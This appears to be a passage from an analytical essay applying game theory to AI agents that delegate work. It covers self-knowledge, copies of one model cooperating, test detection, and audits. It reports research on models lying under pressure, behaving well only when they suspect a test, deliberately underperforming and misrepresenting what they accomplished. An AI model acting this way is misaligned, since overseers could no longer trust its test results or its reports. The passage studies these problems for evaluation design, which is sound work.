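The agent's expected payoff is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, whereas honesty would have given it 1. This prediction is sensible, but it isn't an equilibrium, because the agent is wrong about what the evaluator will do. The prediction can also depend on what is assumed about the lowest level of reasoning. In the map game, if the partner at the lowest level is assumed to put the row first, every level above it does too, and the same is true for the column.

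Chandrasekaran and colleagues combine beliefs of limited depth with equilibrium, using Willemien Kets's 2014 framework. An agent whose beliefs stop at a given level can't tell apart partners that differ only at deeper levels, so those partners must act alike in equilibrium. Every equilibrium in Kets's framework is also a Bayesian Nash equilibrium of the ordinary model, but the framework excludes ordinary equilibria in which behaviour depends on distinctions the agents can't draw.

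Foxabbott and colleagues also mention *belief-free equilibria*, which may not exist. In these, a player's strategy is right whatever the hidden facts are, so the player never has to update its beliefs. The delegation game has a simple example of an equilibrium that doesn't depend on the exact prior. Its separating equilibrium works for any prior that gives both types some probability, because the lead is certain that a partner who attaches tests is capable and that one who doesn't is weak. Two developers whose priors are 0.4 and 0.6 can therefore both use it. The pooling equilibrium requires a prior of at most 0.5. If weak partners can produce convincing tests for 1 unit of effort, no equilibrium works for every prior. The lead would have to delegate to every capable partner and to no weak one, and a weak partner could then gain 2 by attaching tests.

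This last approach, where available, seems the most practical for agents from different developers. A marketplace could require tests hard enough to separate the types without knowing how many partners are weak, though it would still need to know how hard the tests are for weak partners.

### Agents that don't know their own type

A capable partner in the delegation game knows that it is capable, and therefore that tests will take it 1 unit of effort rather than 4. Language models are much less reliable at predicting what they can do.

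*Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) asked models to estimate their chance of success before each of 1,140 programming tasks. Every model was overconfident, although most predicted better than chance which tasks they would solve. The study then offered each model nine contracts in a row, which paid $1 for success and cost $1 for failure. The model could do half of the jobs, so accepting every contract would earn nothing on average, while accepting only the jobs it could do would earn $0.50 per contract offered. Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 learned from their failures to accept fewer contracts and made more money, while GPT-4.1 hardly changed and earned almost nothing.

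Those models are old, but the problem persists in newer tests. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026), a Gemini agent estimated its success rate at 77% after finishing its tasks, but the actual rate was 22%.

Models are no better at predicting their own conduct. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) used nine sets of tests to measure how often 12 models showed behaviours such as giving in to pushback, lying under pressure and breaking the rules of a task. It then compared how well different sources predicted which situations would bring out each behaviour, using a correlation where 1 is a perfect prediction and 0 is a useless one.

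| Source of the prediction | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| The model, from a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model, asked about "capable AI agents in general" | 0.16 |
| The model, after it saw the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The same, asked about capable AI agents in general | 0.28 |
| The measured behaviour of other models | 0.53 |

The models' answers seem to reflect a theory of how AI agents behave and no special knowledge of themselves. Their answers were also more flattering when the question was about themselves. Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro identified their own tendencies no better than smaller models did.

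A lead agent with good records of other models could often predict its partner's conduct better than the partner could, which nearly reverses the usual assumption that an agent knows its own type best. But these records help least with behaviours on which models differ most. On a test of whether agents followed a policy, the other models' average correlated with a model's behaviour at −0.09, and the model's own report correlated with it at 0.01.

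Tests are weaker evidence of capability when some weak partners are wrong about their own type. Suppose half of the weak partners in the delegation game think they are capable. They attach tests, expecting this to take 1 unit of effort, but it takes them 4. The lead's belief that a partner who attaches tests is capable falls from 1 to 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.3), or about 0.57. The lead still delegates, but its average payoff drops from 2 to 0.5. If more than two thirds of weak partners make this mistake, the belief falls below 0.5 and the lead stops delegating.

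A modeller can preserve the assumption that a player always knows its own type by defining the type as what the player believes about its ability. The two types become "confident" and "unconfident", and nobody in the game knows the partner's actual ability. The prior then has to include how often confident partners are capable, which a marketplace could estimate from its records.

This reply works only if agents act on what they believe about themselves, and the evidence on that is mixed. Barkan and colleagues found that their models made roughly rational decisions given their inflated estimates. Wang (2026) tested 16 models in *MIRROR* and found that they had some idea of which subjects they were weak in but failed to act on it. Showing the models their own calibration scores made no significant difference, but an external control on what they could do cut the rate of confident failures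 from 60% to 14.3%.

Training may help agents predict their own behaviour. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) reports that small agents rewarded for stating a confidence that matched their results learned to recognise earlier which tasks they would fail. But training can also change the type the agent is meant to learn about. When Blandfort and Pawar trained models on records of the models' own behaviour, that behaviour changed, so the models' descriptions of themselves were partly out of date.

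### Copies that choose alike

When a player in an equilibrium considers a different action, it assumes that the other players' strategies stay the same. This assumption is odd if another player is a copy of it with the same weights and prompt, since any reasoning that changes one copy's mind would change the other's too.

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) develops a theory of agents that take this into account. An ordinary Bayesian agent has beliefs about its surroundings, including other agents, while an *embedded Bayesian agent* has beliefs about whole "universes", each of which describes its own behaviour as well as everyone else's. It therefore learns from its own actions. When it cooperates, it assigns more probability to universes in which agents like it cooperate, and so becomes more confident that a similar partner will cooperate.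 Agents may be similar because they share an origin, such as the same underlying model, or because two developers arrived at the same solution.

Their main example is a prisoner's dilemma that two agents play only once. The table gives the lead's payoff.

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Lead cooperates | 2 | 0 |
| Lead defects | 3 | 1 |

Suppose the lead thinks that its partner is an exact copy with probability 0.7, and otherwise an unrelated agent that cooperates half the time. If the lead treats its own choice as evidence about the copy's, its expected payoffs are

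cooperate: 0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × (0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 0) = 1.7

defect: 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × (0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 1) = 1.3.

The lead should cooperate. In general, cooperation is better by 2α − 1, where α is the probability that the other agent is a copy, so the lead cooperates when α is more than half. How often the unrelated agent cooperates makes no difference.

The objection comes from *causal decision theory*, which judges an action only by what it causes. The lead's choice doesn't cause the partner's, even if the partner is a copy, and defecting earns the lead 1 more whatever the partner does. On this view, it is a mistake to cooperate because doing so is evidence that the copy will cooperate too. Meulemans and colleagues side with *evidential decision theory*, which judges an action by the outcome one would expect on learning that one had taken it. Two exact copies each get 2 if they reason evidentially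 and 1 if they reason causally.

Copies can also discover that they are copies. In another example, two identical agents play repeatedly, each caring only about the current round and not knowing that the other is identical. Let α be the probability each assigns to the other being a copy. Suppose α starts at 0.25, and an unrelated agent would have a 50% chance of matching each defection. Both agents defect in round 1, which raises α to 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.75 × 0.5) = 0.4. They defect again in round 2, which raises α to about 0.57. Because α is now above one half, they cooperate from round 3 on. If α starts too low and an unrelated agent is likely enough to always defect, α never exceeds one half and they defect forever.

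Meulemans and colleagues define an *embedded equilibrium* to describe such outcomes. Each player's strategy must be a best response, as in a Nash equilibrium, but the players evaluate deviations using a shared account of how their strategies depend on one another. Every Nash equilibrium is an embedded equilibrium because, under the shared account, the strategies may be independent. Mutual cooperation in the one-shot prisoner's dilemma is also an embedded equilibrium, although it isn't a Nash equilibrium.

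That outcome depends on what each agent believes its copy would have done if the agent had defected, which neither observes because both always cooperate. Like Kreps and Wilson, Meulemans and colleagues derive this belief from trembles, or small mistakes. In their example, both agents defect together with probability ε and otherwise cooperate together. An agent that imagines defecting therefore expects its copy to defect too, and prefers the payoff of 2 from cooperating to the 1 it expects from defecting. If the agents' mistakes were independent, it would expect its copy to cooperate, and would prefer the 3 it expects from defecting to the 2 from cooperating. Play is the same in both cases, so the two decision theories disagree about off-path beliefs, and observing more play cannot settle which is right.

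The standard model allows types to be correlated through a common prior. If two agents run on the same weights, the prior can assign a high probability to both being capable or both being weak, and each can use its own ability to estimate its partner's. This accounts for shared strengths and faults, which probably matter more in practice than the agents' tendency to make the same decisions. But correlated types don't support cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, because each player still treats the other's strategy as fixed when considering whether to deviate.

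Real copies are also less alike than the thought experiment requires. Agents built on one model usually have different prompts and memories, and even with the same prompt they choose their words partly at random. If two copies each cooperate with probability *p* and draw independently, they sometimes take different actions. Each copy's expected payoff is 1 + *p*, so the best shared rule is still always to cooperate. But because the draws are independent, an agent that already knows *p* learns nothing about its copy's action from its own.

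### Agents that suspect a test

A partner's past conduct is weaker evidence of its type when selfish partners imitate cooperative ones, and it can be worthless if the partner recognises when it is being tested.

Suppose a partner is either *steady*, meaning that it always does its work properly, or *opportunistic*, meaning that it does so only when it suspects a test. The lead thinks it is steady with probability 0.6 and gives it 20 test jobs, all of which it does well. If an opportunistic partner recognises every test, both types pass with certainty, and Bayes' rule gives

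0.6 × 1 / (0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 1) = 0.6.

The lead has learned nothing, and a thousand more tests of the same kind would teach it nothing either.

The result changes quickly if the partner sometimes fails to recognise a test. If it recognises each one with probability 0.99, it passes all 20 with probability 0.82, and doing so raises the lead's belief to 0.65. If it recognises each one with probability 0.9, it passes them all with probability only 0.12, and doing so raises the belief to about 0.93. Disguising the tests even imperfectly therefore helps, as long as the lead runs enough of them.

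Current models can often tell tests from real use. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models records of both and asked which was which. A model's score is the chance that it rates a random test as more test-like than a random record of real use, so guessing would score 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of the three closed-model developers scored higher than its predecessors.

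This measures what models can recognise when asked, not whether they think about it while working or act on it. According to *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), earlier experiments that raised or lowered a model's awareness of a test changed its behaviour, but the size and direction varied between models. A model might behave well because it is being observed, or badly because it thinks nothing it does is real, and its written reasoning won't reliably show which. In the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), a developer that checked its own model for remarks about being tested warns that their absence isn't evidence that the model is unaware.

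An agent that suspects a test has a belief about which game it is playing, much like the agent in Foxabbott and colleagues' example. A modeller can add that belief to the agent's type, but a tester needs to ensure that the agent holds the same belief in tests as in use. An opportunistic partner that works properly only when it suspects a test, and suspects one in 90% of tests, will pass 90% of them. Those results are an accurate guide if it also suspects a test in 90% of real jobs, but if it suspects one in only 1% of real jobs, it will do only 1% of its real work properly.

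*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) tried to close this gap for GPT-5.2 by simulating real use. Signs of test awareness were roughly 100 to 1,000 times as common in traditional alignment tests as in real use, but in the simulations they were within a factor of 2.6 of the real rate. A lead could go further and check a random sample of real jobs after the partner has finished them, which leaves no artificial test to detect. However, it would find out about bad work only after paying for it.

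### What records, audits and disclosed instructions can establish

An agent might also come with a signed identity record, which could establish which model and version it runs on. How useful this is depends on what a lead wants to predict. Blandfort and Pawar roughly estimate that only about 4% of the reliable variation in which school and university subjects a model found hard was specific to that model. The figure was up to 97% for following a policy as an agent. Knowing the model therefore helps most with predicting conduct in agentic work, but only if somebody has measured that model in similar work. The record doesn't cover the agent's prompt, tools or memory, and it goes out of date if the developer changes the weights.

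An audit can show how a particular configuration behaved under the audit's conditions. Like a work history, it reveals more about ability than about aims. It gives only a lower bound on ability, since an agent may deliberately underperform. If the agent recognizes that it is being tested, the audit may provide no reliable evidence of its aims. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that an outside evaluator declined to give an alignment assessment of one frontier model because the model mentioned being tested so often that the evaluator considered its own results unreliable.

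Disclosed instructions can establish what an operator told the agent if someone other than the agent vouches for them. *Agentic Large Language Models* reviews research that found agents systematically misrepresent whom they serve and what their actions have accomplished, so an agent's own account of its instructions isn't proof. Even genuine instructions don't prove an agent's type in the way verifiable disclosure requires, because the agent may not follow them and its memory may contain other instructions.

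An identity record and verified instructions are more useful together, because a lead with access to the same model can then run a copy of the partner with the same instructions and tools, give it the job in question and see what it does. However, the copy would lack the partner's private memory and might recognise the trial as a test.
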